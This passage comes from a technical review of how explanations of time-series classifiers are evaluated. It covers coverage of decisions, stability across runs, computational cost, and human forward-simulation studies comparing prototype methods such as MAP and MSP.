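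A gets its perfect score for "normal" by answering "normal" whenever it finds no spike. An evaluator who required a positive reason for each decision would credit it with none of the 60. This default seems acceptable if the model also answers "normal" when it detects nothing unusual, but whether it does needs to be tested separately.

The gap between agreement and coverage of decisions could be large on real data. In Wafer, a semiconductor production dataset, about 11% of the training series and 12% of the test series are abnormal. Monke and colleagues report an output agreement of 0.93 for two MAP models on this dataset. If the classifier labels about 12% of the series abnormal and all the disagreements fall in that class, the prototypes miss more than half of the abnormal decisions. But they may also miss very few, and it is impossible to tell which from the agreement score alone.

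Coverage of a model's decisions can be measured only if the explanation gives a label. A decision tree does this, and so does a set of prototypes if each series takes the label of its nearest prototype. For ECLAD-ts and L2GTX, an evaluator would first have to add a rule that turns patterns into a prediction, and the measured coverage would depend partly on that rule.

### The data's groups and MSP's zeros

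ProtoScore's input completeness measures whether the prototypes represent the groups in the data. Within each true class, Monke and colleagues cluster the latent codes with k-means, try 2 to 15 clusters, and choose the number by silhouette score. A cluster $C_j$ with centre $\mu_j$ counts as represented if at least one prototype $p$ satisfies

$$\lVert p - \mu_j \rVert_2 < \frac{1}{|C_j|}\sum_{z \in C_j} \lVert z - \mu_j \rVert_2.$$

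The right-hand side is the average distance of the cluster's members from its centre. Input completeness is the fraction of clusters that are represented.

Monke and colleagues trained five models with each method on ECG200, for different lengths of time and with four prototypes each.

| Model | MAP: output agreement | MAP: input completeness | MSP: output agreement | MSP: input completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
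| 1 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.00 |

MSP scored zero because its prototypes were farther from the cluster centres than the average cluster member was. Its output agreement can still be high, because a prototype at the far edge of the "fault" region gets the label "fault".

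The training records also make the three perfect agreement scores weaker evidence. MSP models 1 and 2 trained for a single pass through the data and had classification losses of 0.64 and 0.75, and model 3 had a loss of 1.48. A model that gave both classes a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. These three models may have given nearly every series the same label, in which case almost any prototype would produce high agreement. Their prototypes also started at random positions and had little time to move. Model 5 is better evidence that the two measures diverge, because it trained for 200 passes, reached a loss of 0.12 and still had an input completeness of 0.00.

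The methods' designs probably contribute. MAP's prototypes are k-means centres, and ProtoScore's reference groups are k-means clusters in the same latent space, so MAP should do well almost by construction. MSP's loss pulls each prototype towards the nearest encoded series, which can lie at the edge of a cluster, and its diversity term pushes the prototypes apart.

MAP's scores on ECG200 seem to depend more on the number of clusters than on the quality of the prototypes. Model 1 had six clusters, four of which were represented, so its score was 0.67. The other scores match 4/5, 4/6 and 4/7, as if all four prototypes had passed every time and only the number of clusters had changed.

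Tighter clusters make the test harder to pass. If the members of a cluster are on average 2 units from its centre, a prototype 1.5 units from the centre passes. If further training reduces that average to 1 unit and the prototype stays where it is, it fails, even though it represents the cluster no worse than before. This effect follows from the formula. Monke and colleagues cite MAP on Wafer as an example, but the results there are not clear evidence, since the two models with equally well-separated clusters scored 0.00 and 0.75. Small changes in the data can also affect the score. After Monke and colleagues added noise to 3% of the series in an artificial dataset, the input completeness of one MSP model fell from 0.33 to 0.11 with the same prototypes.

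Input completeness can also be high when output agreement is low. On FordA, two MAP models had an input completeness of 1.00 but an output agreement of 0.47, which is about chance level for two classes. Their prototypes represented every group in the autoencoder's latent space but revealed almost nothing about the classifier's decisions, so input completeness cannot be used to measure coverage of those decisions.

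### Covering a dataset with a few local explanations

Coverage can also determine which explanations to show. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) starts with hundreds of local explanations and keeps a few that together cover most of a dataset. This general method was not designed for time series. Its twelve test datasets are tables, and even the hourly air-quality measurements enter the model as separate rows.

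Each local explanation $g_i$ is a simple model, usually a linear one that imitates the full model around one data item. ExplainReduce applies every $g_i$ to every item $x_j$ and records the loss $\ell$, the error relative to the full model's prediction $\hat{y}_j$. A set $S$ of explanations covers an item if at least one of them has a loss no greater than a threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$C(S, \varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\Big|\Big\{\, j : \min_{i \in S} \ell(g_i(x_j), \hat{y}_j) \le \varepsilon \Big\}\Big|.$$

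This version of coverage of decisions also works for numerical predictions. It is the share of items whose smallest loss is at or below a threshold. Suppose the smallest losses on four items are 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30. Coverage is 0.50 with a threshold of 0.05 and 0.75 with a threshold of 0.10, so a coverage figure means little without its threshold. By default, Seppäläinen and colleagues set the threshold at the 30th percentile of the full model's training losses, which makes the test stricter for more accurate models. The fidelity of the selected set varied little for thresholds between the 10th and 50th percentiles.

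ExplainReduce can select for coverage, for low average loss, or for an equally weighted mix of the two. Seppäläinen and colleagues usually began with 500 local explanations and varied the number they kept:

- **Fidelity**, which they measure as average loss on test data, improved quickly and levelled off after about five explanations. On several datasets, five did as well as all 500 or better.
- **Coverage** of the training data rose with the number of explanations, and a small set came close to the full one. Selecting for coverage gave the best results, with the mix almost equal.
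- **Instability**, the average loss when an item's explanation is applied to its five nearest neighbours, was also about as low for a small set as for the full one. Selecting for low loss had a slight advantage.

The coverage figures are somewhat inflated because the minimum in the formula selects, for each item, the explanation that best matches the model's prediction. A reader with a new item has to decide which explanation applies. Seppäläinen and colleagues use the one assigned to the nearest training item, which may not be the best match.

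The results on Adult, a dataset of census records, show why coverage and fidelity need separate scores. A single linear model had a lower average loss on the test data than the full sets of local explanations but covered only about 60% of the training items.

### Greedy selection and its guarantee

Finding the best small set exactly is usually impractical because there are about 255 billion ways to choose 5 of 500 explanations. ExplainReduce therefore uses greedy selection. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the explanation that covers the most uncovered items, until the set has $k$ members.

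Greedy selection can miss the best set of rules. Suppose there are ten fault signals and three candidate rules. Rule X covers signals 3 to 8, rule Y covers 1 to 5, and rule Z covers 6 to 10. If two rules are allowed, greedy selection takes X first because it covers six signals. Adding either Y or Z then brings the total to only eight, whereas Y and Z together would have covered all ten.

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that the shortfall has a limit. Coverage has diminishing returns: an explanation never adds more to a large set than it would have added to a smaller set contained in it. At any step, adding all $k$ members of the best set would close the whole gap between the current coverage and the best possible coverage. At least one of them must therefore close $1/k$ of the gap by itself, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After $k$ steps, at most $(1 - 1/k)^k$ of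 the gap remains, so

$$C_{\text{greedy}} \ge \left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^k\right) C_{\text{best}} \ge \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right) C_{\text{best}} \approx 0.63\, C_{\text{best}}.$$

The bound is 75% for two rules, where the example reached 80%, and 67% for five. The guarantee is relative to the best set of the same size, so if no five explanations can cover more than half of the data, greedy selection might cover only a third. When Seppäläinen and colleagues chose 5 of 100 explanations made with LIME, greedy selection did much better than the bound, averaging 97% to 99% of the optimal coverage, depending on the dataset.

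*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, used greedy selection to choose which local explanations a person with limited time should read, scoring each set by how many important features it contained. In L2GTX, Mekonnen and colleagues apply the same idea to event clusters. The approximation guarantee for greedy selection still holds because the score adds up the importance of the clusters covered so far. However, the guarantee applies to that total importance, not to the share of the classifier's decisions that a reader could reproduce.

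### Rare but costly behaviour

Greedy selection covers rare behaviour last. In one experiment in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification* (2012), the algorithm chose 3,372 prototypes, and each one after the first 458 covered a single training point. That is too many prototypes for anyone to read, but stopping at 458 leaves out every case that resembles no other, including any that are important.

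An evaluator who knows the costs can include them. If $w_i$ is the cost of overlooking signal $i$, weighted coverage is

$$C_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{1}[\,i \text{ is covered}\,]}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Suppose overlooking a spike fault costs 1,000 euros and overlooking a drift fault costs 50,000. A covers 75% of the fault decisions but only about 6% of the total cost of overlooking those faults (30,000 of 530,000 euros). Reporting the class with the lowest coverage is a simpler safeguard, but it would not reveal the missing drifts here, because spikes and drifts belong to the same class.

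Both remedies require someone to know which cases matter most. When nobody does, an engineer can start by examining the uncovered cases. The survey on combinatorial optimisation describes "criticisms", real data points that show where a set of prototypes fails to represent the data. The selection favours points in poorly represented regions and penalises similarity among the chosen points. Simply listing the ten fault decisions that A misses would show an engineer ten drifting curves. The diversity term in INSIGHTS can also reveal unusual events.

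Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, give an example from image classification. Among the training images of cartons, they found a cluster of cats sitting in cartons, far from the typical cases. The model was using features of the cats to recognise cartons. This cluster received its own prototype only when they increased the number of prototypes.

Dreyer and colleagues use "coverage" in another sense, to mean the share of held-out predictions that their method assigns to the correct known strategy. They treated eight related animal classes as the known strategies and fitted eight prototypes. Across three networks, coverage was 56% to 71% when the prototypes were based on how much each internal feature contributed to the prediction, and 25% to 42% when they were based on average activations. Adding more prototypes raised coverage but made the prototypes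 less stable. The difference between contributions and activations may matter for explanation by example, which clusters activations and could merge series that the model treats differently. Nobody seems to have run the comparison on time series.

### Patterns that shift in time

Any measure that counts a series as covered when it lies close to a prototype depends on the distance metric. Suppose a fault prototype is flat except for a spike of height 2 at step 50, and a fault signal has the same spike at step 70. The Euclidean distance between them is $\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.8$, because the curves differ at both steps. A normal, flat signal is only 2 away from the prototype, so it is closer than the real fault. Dynamic time warping, the alignment-based distance that INSIGHTS uses, can match the two spikes, which gives a distance of 0 for the shifted fault and still 2 for the flat signal.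 With a threshold of 1, the fault is covered only under dynamic time warping.

ProtoScore uses only Euclidean distance because Monke and colleagues wanted one framework for images and time series. They suggest letting users choose a distance suited to their data. But ProtoScore measures distances between latent codes, so the effect of a time shift also depends on the encoder. MSP's encoder averages its filter responses over time, unlike MAP's linear encoder, so a shift probably changes the distance less for MSP than for MAP.

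A shift in time can even inflate coverage. If spikes at steps 50 and 70 end up in one MAP cluster, the cluster is wide and its threshold is loose, so even a blurred prototype at the cluster's centre easily meets it.

Explanations tied to fixed time steps have a similar problem. In *REX*, Liu and Zhang (2022) extended two local methods, LIME and Anchors, with conditions on relative position, such as "a value like this one, followed by that one at least three steps later". Anchors gives conditions sufficient for a prediction. They tested the extension on a network that detects anomalies in heartbeat recordings, using 10,000 altered copies of each input. Average coverage, here the share of copies to which an explanation applied, rose from 4.6% to 8.7% for Anchors and from 8.2% to 30.7% for LIME. Precision, the share of correct predictions, rose from 75.3% to 88.1% for LIME but fell from 99.3%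 to 93.5% for Anchors. The test included only nine anomalous inputs. Some of the copies also had points deleted or swapped, which puts explanations with fixed positions at a disadvantage.

Alignment can also hide differences that affect the model's output. If a valve should open at step 50 but opens at step 70, the delay may be the fault, and unrestricted time warping would count the late opening as covered by a prototype of a normal one. Limiting how far the alignment may shift a point, say to ten steps, would distinguish the two openings. An evaluator can choose the limit by shifting the pattern by different amounts in a few series and rerunning the model. If the label stays the same for every shift tested, an alignment-based distance fits the model's behaviour. If the label changes after ten steps, a series with a larger shift needs its own prototype.

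## How stability and cost are measured

Most explanation methods involve random choices, so a second run can produce a different explanation of the same model. Repeating the run would reveal this, but each repetition takes computing time and, for some methods, expert time.

### Four sources of change

An explanation can change for four reasons:

- **Retraining the model.** New starting weights can lead to a model that is just as accurate but relies on other patterns.
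- **Rerunning the explainer on the same model.** k-means starts from random centres, MAP's autoencoder starts from random weights, and L2GTX samples series at random and alters random segments of them.
- **Changing the explainer's settings**, above all the number of concepts.
- **Adding noise to the input.** A slightly different recording of the same heartbeat may get a different explanation.

If an explanation changes between reruns on the same model, the explainer is clearly the cause. A change after retraining may instead reflect a change in the model. For example, if the retrained model no longer reacts to drift, a faithful explanation should no longer include drift.

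Published experiments rarely separate variation in model training from variation in concept extraction. Holzapfel and colleagues trained ten models per architecture with seeds 0 to 9 and used each model's seed for its concept extraction too. Suppose a spike concept has an importance of 0.9 with seed 0 and 0.3 with seed 1. Either the two models treat spikes differently or the clustering came out differently. Rerunning the extraction on the first model with new seeds would help show which. Similar scores, such as 0.88, 0.91 and 0.90, would suggest that the models differ, while scattered scores, such as 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, would suggest that the clustering is unstable. The published box plots also pool results for 3, 5, 10, 15 and 20 concepts, so the width of each box reflects changes in the model, the extraction seed and the number of concepts.

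Mekonnen and colleagues ran L2GTX with three seeds and describe the resulting explanations as structurally stable. But their confidence intervals are for global faithfulness, the average $R^2$ of the local surrogates. This average could stay the same even if the events shown to the reader differed in every run. It is also unclear whether the classifier was retrained for each seed. Three runs are few even for estimating how much the average varies. For the LSTM-FCN on GunPoint, the interval was ±0.086 at the 75th merge percentile and ±0.011 at the 95th, although merging cannot affect the fit of any single surrogate.

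All the concept extraction methods that Holzapfel and colleagues tested were sensitive to their settings, especially the number of concepts. For ECLAD-ts, part of this sensitivity comes from dividing each concept's relevance by the maximum. Suppose the spike has a raw relevance of 4 and the background 2, which gives importance scores of 1 and 0.5. With one more cluster, the spike might split into a rising edge with a relevance of 3 and a falling edge with a relevance of 1. The maximum is now 3, so the background's score rises to 0.67, although neither the model nor the background has changed. Comparing the unscaled values would avoid this.

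### Matching concepts between runs

Clusters are numbered arbitrarily, so concept 3 in one run may be concept 7 in the next. An evaluator has to match the concepts in two runs before comparing the runs.

When a method marks stretches of the signal, its masks from different runs can be compared on the same series. If a concept covers steps 41 to 60 in one run and steps 46 to 65 in another, the masks share 15 steps and together cover 25, so the overlap is 15/25 = 0.60. This also works for two different models, because the masks refer to the signal, not the network. Holzapfel and colleagues use a distance between masks to match concepts with planted patterns. The same distance could match concepts from two runs, though they do not report doing this.

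Comparing cluster centres is quicker, but with ECLAD-ts it works only within one model. Filter 12 of a retrained network has no particular relation to filter 12 of the original, so the distance between centres from the two networks doesn't measure how similar the concepts are. L2GTX's event clusters can be compared across models because their centres consist of times, durations, gradients and values. L2GTX already merges clusters from different series by the distance between their centres, and an evaluator could match clusters from different runs in the same way.

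It also matters whether two concepts may share a partner. Suppose the first run finds a spike and a drift, while both concepts from the second run capture the spike:

| Overlap with the first run | Spike | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 of the second run | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Concept 2 of the second run | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In this example, the first run finds a spike and a drift, and the second finds two concepts that are both closest to the spike. If we match each concept from the second run to its closest concept from the first, both match the spike and the average overlap is 0.85. The explanation looks stable even though the drift has disappeared. If we allow each concept only one match, the best pairing has overlaps of 0.9 and 0.2, and the average drops to 0.55. One-to-one matching seems the better default, with unmatched concepts reported separately when the two runs produce different numbers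 of concepts.

If the explanations give labels, an evaluator can compare those labels and skip the matching. In the invented example of 100 signals, explanations A and B give the same label to 85 and differ on the 15 that match B's drift concept. However, this comparison would miss a change in the reasons for a label, for example from spikes to a calibration pulse that accompanies every spike.

### Consistency between retrained models

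ProtoScore's Consistency score compares the prototypes of a base model with those of $N_R$ further models. Monke and colleagues handle the matching by decoding each new prototype into a curve with its own decoder, encoding the curve with the base model's encoder, and pairing it with the base prototype of the same cluster. The score is

$$CS = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{M N_R}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N_R}\lVert p_{\text{base},i} - p_{\text{new},i,j}\rVert_2\right),$$

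where $M$ is the number of prototypes. It is 1 if all the distances are zero and approaches 0 as they grow.

MSP's score doesn't measure the explainer alone, because its prototypes are part of the classifier and retraining changes both. Whether MAP's score does depends on which parts were retrained in the extra runs, which Monke and colleagues describe only as "additional models trained under the same conditions". Their five MAP models for ECG200 all have the same classification loss, 0.57, which suggests that they share one classifier. If the extra runs also used that classifier, MAP's score, unlike MSP's, reflects only changes in the autoencoder.

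As printed, the formula depends on the scale of the latent space. A mean distance of 1.0 gives a score of $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$. If we halve every coordinate of the latent space, including the prototypes, and enlarge the weights of the following layers to compensate, every prediction and decoded curve stays the same, but the mean distance falls to 0.5 and the score rises to $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$.

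The number of dimensions has a similar effect. The MAP models for ECG200 have 20 latent dimensions and the MSP models have 4. If two matching prototypes differ by 0.3 in every coordinate, their distance is $0.3\sqrt{20} \approx 1.34$ for MAP and $0.3\sqrt{4} = 0.6$ for MSP, which gives Consistency scores of 0.26 and 0.55. Monke and colleagues found that MSP had higher Consistency on ECG200 (up to 0.60, against 0.46 for MAP) and suggest MSP for applications where Consistency matters most. The difference in dimensions alone could produce a gap of that size.

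The published code may correct for scale. Monke and colleagues call the distance "normalized", although the printed formula contains no scaling term. They also state that all their metrics lie between 0 and 1, but the printed formula for Contrastivity, the average distance between a model's own prototypes, has no upper limit. Anyone comparing Consistency scores should check the code first. A simple correction would be to divide the mean distance between matching prototypes by the mean distance between pairs of encoded series. If these are 1.0 and 4.0, the score is $e^{-0.25} \approx 0.78$, and halving the coordinates does not change it.

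Decoding a prototype and re-encoding the resulting curve does not return exactly the original code, so the score would be below 1 even if a retrained model produced the same curve as the base model. This error could be large for MSP on FordA and FordB, where the validation error was about 1.00 for every model. A decoder that always returned a flat line at the mean would have the same error on series normalised to a variance of 1. The decoded prototypes may therefore look almost alike, in which case Consistency would measure little of what the models learned.

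### Continuity under noise

Continuity, ProtoScore's measure of sensitivity to noise, leaves the model and its prototypes unchanged. Monke and colleagues add Gaussian noise to each series $x_i$, with a standard deviation of 5% of the average range of values. For heartbeats that typically range from −2 to 3, this would be 0.25. They then find the nearest prototype for the original and for the noisy copy $x_i'$, and calculate

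$$CN = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert p_{x_i} - p_{x_i'}\rVert_2\right).$$

A series adds to the sum only if the noise moves it to a different prototype. If 5 of 100 series move to a prototype 2 units away, the mean distance is 0.1 and the score is 0.90. This formula is as sensitive to the scale of the latent space as the Consistency formula.

The table shows the range of both scores over the four or five models trained with each method.

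| Dataset | MAP: Consistency | MSP: Consistency | MAP: Continuity | MSP: Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG200 | 0.28–0.46 | 0.37–0.60 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.83–1.00 |
| Wafer | 0.28–0.79 | 0.32–0.48 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.23–1.00 |
| SAWSINE (artificial shapes) | 0.32–0.76 | 0.16–0.44 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.87–0.95 |
| FordA | 0.32–0.39 | 0.31–0.54 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.50–0.61 |
| FordB | 0.34–0.40 | 0.29–0.42 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.51–0.85 |

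On Wafer, MAP's Consistency rose from 0.28 after one pass through the training data to 0.79 after 20. The prototypes may have converged to the same positions in every run. But MAP's encoder also has a penalty that pushes the codes towards zero, which could have shrunk the whole latent space during training. That would raise Consistency even if the runs disagreed as much as before.

MAP does much better on Continuity, with a large gap on the two Ford datasets. The MSP model that trained longest on Wafer has the lowest score, 0.23. That score corresponds to an average jump of about 1.5 units, so a small amount of noise must have changed the nearest prototype for many series. This would matter to an operator who sees a different "typical case" whenever the sensor reading fluctuates slightly.

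A high Continuity score is not always good. MSP's score on ECG200 fell from 1.00 for the models with the least training to 0.83 for the model with the most. A model whose prototypes are still near their random starting positions may get a perfect score by assigning every series to the same prototype, with or without noise. The formula also leaves out the model's predictions. If noise changes the label from "normal" to "fault", the explanation should change too, but that change lowers the score. Reporting the score separately for series that keep their label would solve this second problem.

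The instability measure that Seppäläinen and colleagues use for ExplainReduce compares an explanation's predictions for neighbouring items with the model's own. It therefore does not penalise an explanation for correctly following a change in the model's output, and it does not depend on the scale of a latent space.

Adding independent noise at every time step tests only one kind of small change. A shift in time, such as a heartbeat that starts three steps late, is at least as likely in practice, and it could affect MAP's linear encoder more than MSP's convolutional one. Nobody seems to have tested whether MAP would keep its lead in Continuity if the evaluator shifted the series instead of adding noise.

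### Repeated runs on a fixed model

TCAV includes a check for randomness in the choice of counterexamples, which affects the direction that represents a concept. Users train the concept vector many times, each time with a different random set of counterexamples. They also train vectors for "random concepts", using randomly chosen series as examples. A t-test then compares the two groups of TCAV scores.

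Suppose ten runs give "slow drift" an average score of 0.75, and ten random concepts average 0.50. If the standard deviation within each group is 0.1, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{0.75 - 0.50}{\sqrt{0.1^2/10 + 0.1^2/10}} \approx 5.6,$$

well above the threshold of about 2.1 for significance at the 5% level. If the standard deviation is 0.3, $t$ is only about 1.9 and the evaluator should discard the concept or do more runs. With 100 runs per group and the same averages, $t$ would be about 5.9.

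The test keeps the trained model and the concept examples fixed and varies only the counterexamples, so it measures how much the result depends on the choice of counterexamples. A vector can therefore pass every time even if it represents the machine the examples came from instead of drift. An evaluator could catch this by retraining the vector with one machine left out at a time. Someone who tests 20 concepts also needs a stricter threshold, because at the 5% level about one in 20 meaningless concepts would pass by chance.

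Without such a check, importance scores can be incoherent. For several seeds and numbers of concepts, Holzapfel and colleagues could not get coherent scores from ConceptSHAP with any tuning, even though they changed two of the loss weights to help it converge.

Besides redundant concepts, the random approximation of the Shapley values is a likely cause of instability. With 20 equally good concepts, each should receive 5% of the credit on average. If each iteration credits only the first concept in one random order, the standard error after $n$ iterations is $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95/n}$. For the 20 iterations that Holzapfel and colleagues used, this is 0.049, about as large as the share being estimated. Reducing the error to a tenth of that would take 2,000 iterations.

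It is unclear how much of the failure is due to the method and how much to this setup, because the seeds changed the model along with the explainer and there is no count of failed runs. Rerunning ConceptSHAP on one fixed model, first with 20 iterations and then with 2,000, would show whether the sampling caused the failure.

### Counting the operations

Running times depend on hardware and code quality, so it helps to count the operations as well. The table lists the main ones, with an example for each method. The number of altered copies for L2GTX and the labelling time for TCAV are illustrative assumptions.

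| Method | What has to be done | Example |
|---|---|---|
| MAP | Train an autoencoder and pass each reconstruction through the classifier | 3,601 series × 50 passes ≈ 180,000 reconstructions |
| ECLAD-ts | Run each series forwards and backwards through the model once; cluster a descriptor for every time step | 2,560 series × 500 steps = 1.28 million descriptors |
| ConceptSHAP | Learn the concepts, then refit a small network for each subset of concepts | 20 orders × 20 concepts = up to 400 refits |
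| C-SHAP | Run the model on recombined versions of each series | 64 subsets × 100 replacements = up to 6,400 model calls per series |
| Parameterised-event tree | Get one label per series, cluster the events, grow a tree | 50 model calls for ECG200 |
| L2GTX | Run the model on altered copies, cluster their events, fit a linear model for each series | 60 series × 1,000 copies = 60,000 model calls |
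| TCAV | Label examples and counterexamples; fit a linear classifier for each run | 200 series × 30 seconds = 100 minutes of labelling per concept |

The MAP example uses FordA and the longest training that Monke and colleagues used on that dataset. With their architecture, the autoencoder for a series of 500 steps has about 257,000 weights, which is small for a neural network. But each training step also needs a gradient through the classifier, so MAP takes a lot of computation when the classifier is large. Obermair trained five autoencoders and kept the best, which brings the total to about 900,000 reconstructions. After training, showing the prototypes takes almost no computation.

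For ECLAD-ts, memory may be a bigger constraint than computation. If each descriptor contains 512 four-byte numbers, 1.28 million descriptors take up 2.6 gigabytes. Holzapfel and colleagues use a version of k-means that processes the descriptors in small batches, so they don't all have to be in memory at once. The gradient of the separation measure does not depend on the concepts, because the masks are applied only afterwards. Someone who stores the descriptors and gradients can therefore try 3, 10 and 20 concepts without running the model again.

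Computing exact Shapley values in ConceptSHAP would require a refit for every subset of concepts, which means 1,024 subsets for 10 concepts and more than a million for 20. Its users therefore estimate the values from a random sample of concept orderings, which introduces sampling error. C-SHAP also needs every subset, but it has only six components and runs a trained model each time instead of fitting a new one.

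Mekonnen and colleagues identify the clustering of events, rather than the model calls, as the most demanding stage of L2GTX, particularly for long series or many altered copies. A long, noisy series may contain a hundred events (rises, falls, peaks and troughs), so 1,000 copies would contain 100,000. L2GTX chooses the number of clusters using the silhouette score, which requires comparing every event with every other. If all the events were of one kind, that would be about 5 billion pairs. Mekonnen and colleagues therefore calculate the score on a subset and spread the clustering over several processor cores. A sample of 10,000 events, for example, would have about 50 million pairs.

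Human labour is hard to compare with these measures. At 30 seconds per series, an expert would need more than eight hours to label examples for five TCAV concepts. Finding counterexamples that differ only in the concept would take longer. Extraction methods need less preparation, but someone has to inspect the clusters afterwards and decide what they represent, which is also nontrivial with 20 concepts per model. The time readers need to understand the finished explanation falls under usefulness.

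### Reported running times

Few papers report running times for global explanations of time-series models. Holzapfel and colleagues write that ECLAD-ts is more efficient than methods based on Shapley values, but they report no running times. The claim is plausible because one gradient per series probably takes less computation than hundreds of refits. The size of the advantage depends on the model's size and the number of iterations.

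The closest running times for time series are for local explanations. Liu and Zhang report that Anchors took an average of 665.3 seconds on their heartbeat anomaly detector. Adding the conditions on relative position reduced the average to 476.4 seconds, but the same addition raised it from 48.3 to 77.2 seconds on a network that classifies the sentiment of sentences.

Run times this long matter for any method that builds a global explanation from local ones. Explaining 60 series one after another at 665.3 seconds each would take about 11 hours. L2GTX uses a different local method, which may be much faster, but it also has to explain every sampled series separately.

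Combining the local explanations can be quick. On tabular data, Seppäläinen and colleagues found that ExplainReduce and LIME's selection procedure chose their small sets in seconds. A method that merges rules and one that searches for the exact best set by integer programming took hundreds or thousands of seconds on the same hardware. But 500 local explanations at 665.3 seconds each would take about 92 hours to produce, so saving a few minutes on the selection would hardly matter. Producing fewer explanations would save more time. Seppäläinen and colleagues found that the fidelity of the selected set levelled off as the number of initial explanations grew, so explaining a random sample of items was enough.

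### The price of measuring stability

Measuring stability over ten runs takes ten times as much computation as a single run. If MAP keeps the best of five autoencoders, ten runs require training 50 autoencoders. Varying the number of concepts multiplies the computation again. Holzapfel and colleagues used three artificial datasets, three architectures and ten seeds, which makes 90 trained models. With four methods and five settings for the number of concepts, this comes to 1,800 sets of concepts, although ECLAD and ECLAD-ts can share their clustering.

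The work needed to measure stability depends on the source of change being tested. Testing the effect of retraining requires training the model and running the explainer ten times. Testing the explainer alone requires only one trained model and, for ECLAD-ts, one set of stored descriptors, as long as the evaluator varies only the clustering. Measuring continuity takes even less computation, since it only requires encoding a noisy copy of each series. For TCAV, the labels remain valid in every run, so ten runs take ten times the computation but no additional labelling. An evaluator needs new labels only to test whether a second expert's examples lead to the same result.

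Running the explainer several times can also improve the explanation. One could keep only the concepts that appear in most runs, or match concepts across runs and average their importance. The result should be more stable than that of a single run, but its reported compute must include every run, and a fair comparison would give competing methods the same amount of compute.

The number of runs limits what an evaluator can detect. Suppose an explainer misses the drift concept in 10% of its runs. The chance of seeing at least one such failure is $1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%$ with three runs and $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$ with ten. A 95% chance requires 29 runs.

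## How usefulness to people is tested

Researchers test whether an explanation is useful by giving it to people and measuring what they can then do. In the most common test, a person studies the explanation and then predicts the model's output for new series. Such studies are still rare for time-series models, and most have had between 20 and about 100 participants.

### Predicting the model's output

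Researchers call this test forward simulation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes it from counterfactual simulation, in which a person sees an input, its output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an altered version of that input.

The score is the share of predictions that match the model. *Example or Prototype?* defines it as

$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\,\hat{y}_n = s(x_n, \hat{X}, \hat{Y})\,],$$

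where $\hat{y}_n$ is the model's label for the new series $x_n$, and $s$ is the label that a person gives it after seeing the explanatory curves $\hat{X}$ and their labels $\hat{Y}$. Someone who matches the model on 24 of 30 series scores 0.80.

Other tests with people ask different questions. Suppose the model labels a drifting signal "fault", but the machine is fine and its sensor was only warming up:

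| Test | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | What will the model output? | "Fault" |
| Finding the true answer | Is the machine faulty? | No |
| Detecting a faulty model | Does the model make a systematic mistake? | Yes, it takes warming sensors for faults |
| Rating satisfaction | Was the explanation clear and complete? | None |

A technician who knows that certain drifts are harmless could do badly at forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output, if she answers from her own knowledge instead. Someone else could predict every output correctly without noticing that the model is wrong.

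Some studies test whether people can infer the input from the output. For *ProtoTS* (2025), a forecasting model with built-in prototypes, 24 users saw a forecast with an explanation and answered questions such as which season the day belonged to. They got 77% right with ProtoTS, and 64% and 62% with two other interpretable forecasters. They also rated the usability of ProtoTS at 73 out of 100, compared with 30 and 39 for the other two. These results show that the explanations conveyed something about the inputs, but they don't show that users could predict a new forecast.

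A simulation score also needs a baseline. In a test described in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants first classified texts without an explanation, then predicted the model's output with one. The researchers chose texts on which the models were right 80% to 90% of the time, so participants could not get a perfect score just by classifying every text correctly.

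The choice of test series also matters. In the invented example of 100 signals, explanation A (spikes only) agrees with the model on 90 signals and explanation B (spikes and drifts) on 95. On a test of 15 randomly drawn signals, someone who applied A perfectly would get 13.5 right on average, and someone who applied B perfectly would get 14.25. A test this short could hardly tell the two explanations apart unless it included more drifts than a random draw usually would.

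Researchers can also replace the trained model with a simulated one. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants saw time series with a heatmap and predicted a simulated classifier's label. They practised on 20 series with feedback and then labelled 20 without it. The researchers fixed each classification when they generated the series, so they knew which time points it was based on, which nobody knows for a real trained network.

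### Recorded examples against prototypes

Obermair compared MAP, MSP and explanation by example in a study with students and research staff from CERN and Graz University of Technology. He made a separate survey for each method. Participants saw two explanatory curves per class, then labelled 15 randomly drawn series from each of two datasets, the ECG200 heartbeats and the artificial dataset of four noisy shapes. The main analysis covered 2,190 answers, 30 from each of 73 participants.

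| Method | Participants | ECG200 | Artificial data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 27 | 75.8% | 82.7% | 79.3% |
| Explanation by example | 23 | 68.1% | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| MSP | 23 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 67.2% |

(Obermair does not print the group sizes. They follow from the widths of the confidence intervals for the subgroups, and they add up to 73.)

MAP scored 5.5 percentage points higher than explanation by example and 12.1 points higher than MSP. These scores are the share of all series, healthy and faulty, that people labelled correctly, although the thesis's introduction presents them as the share of faults that people predicted. Someone who labelled every series faulty would find all the faults but still score badly on this measure.

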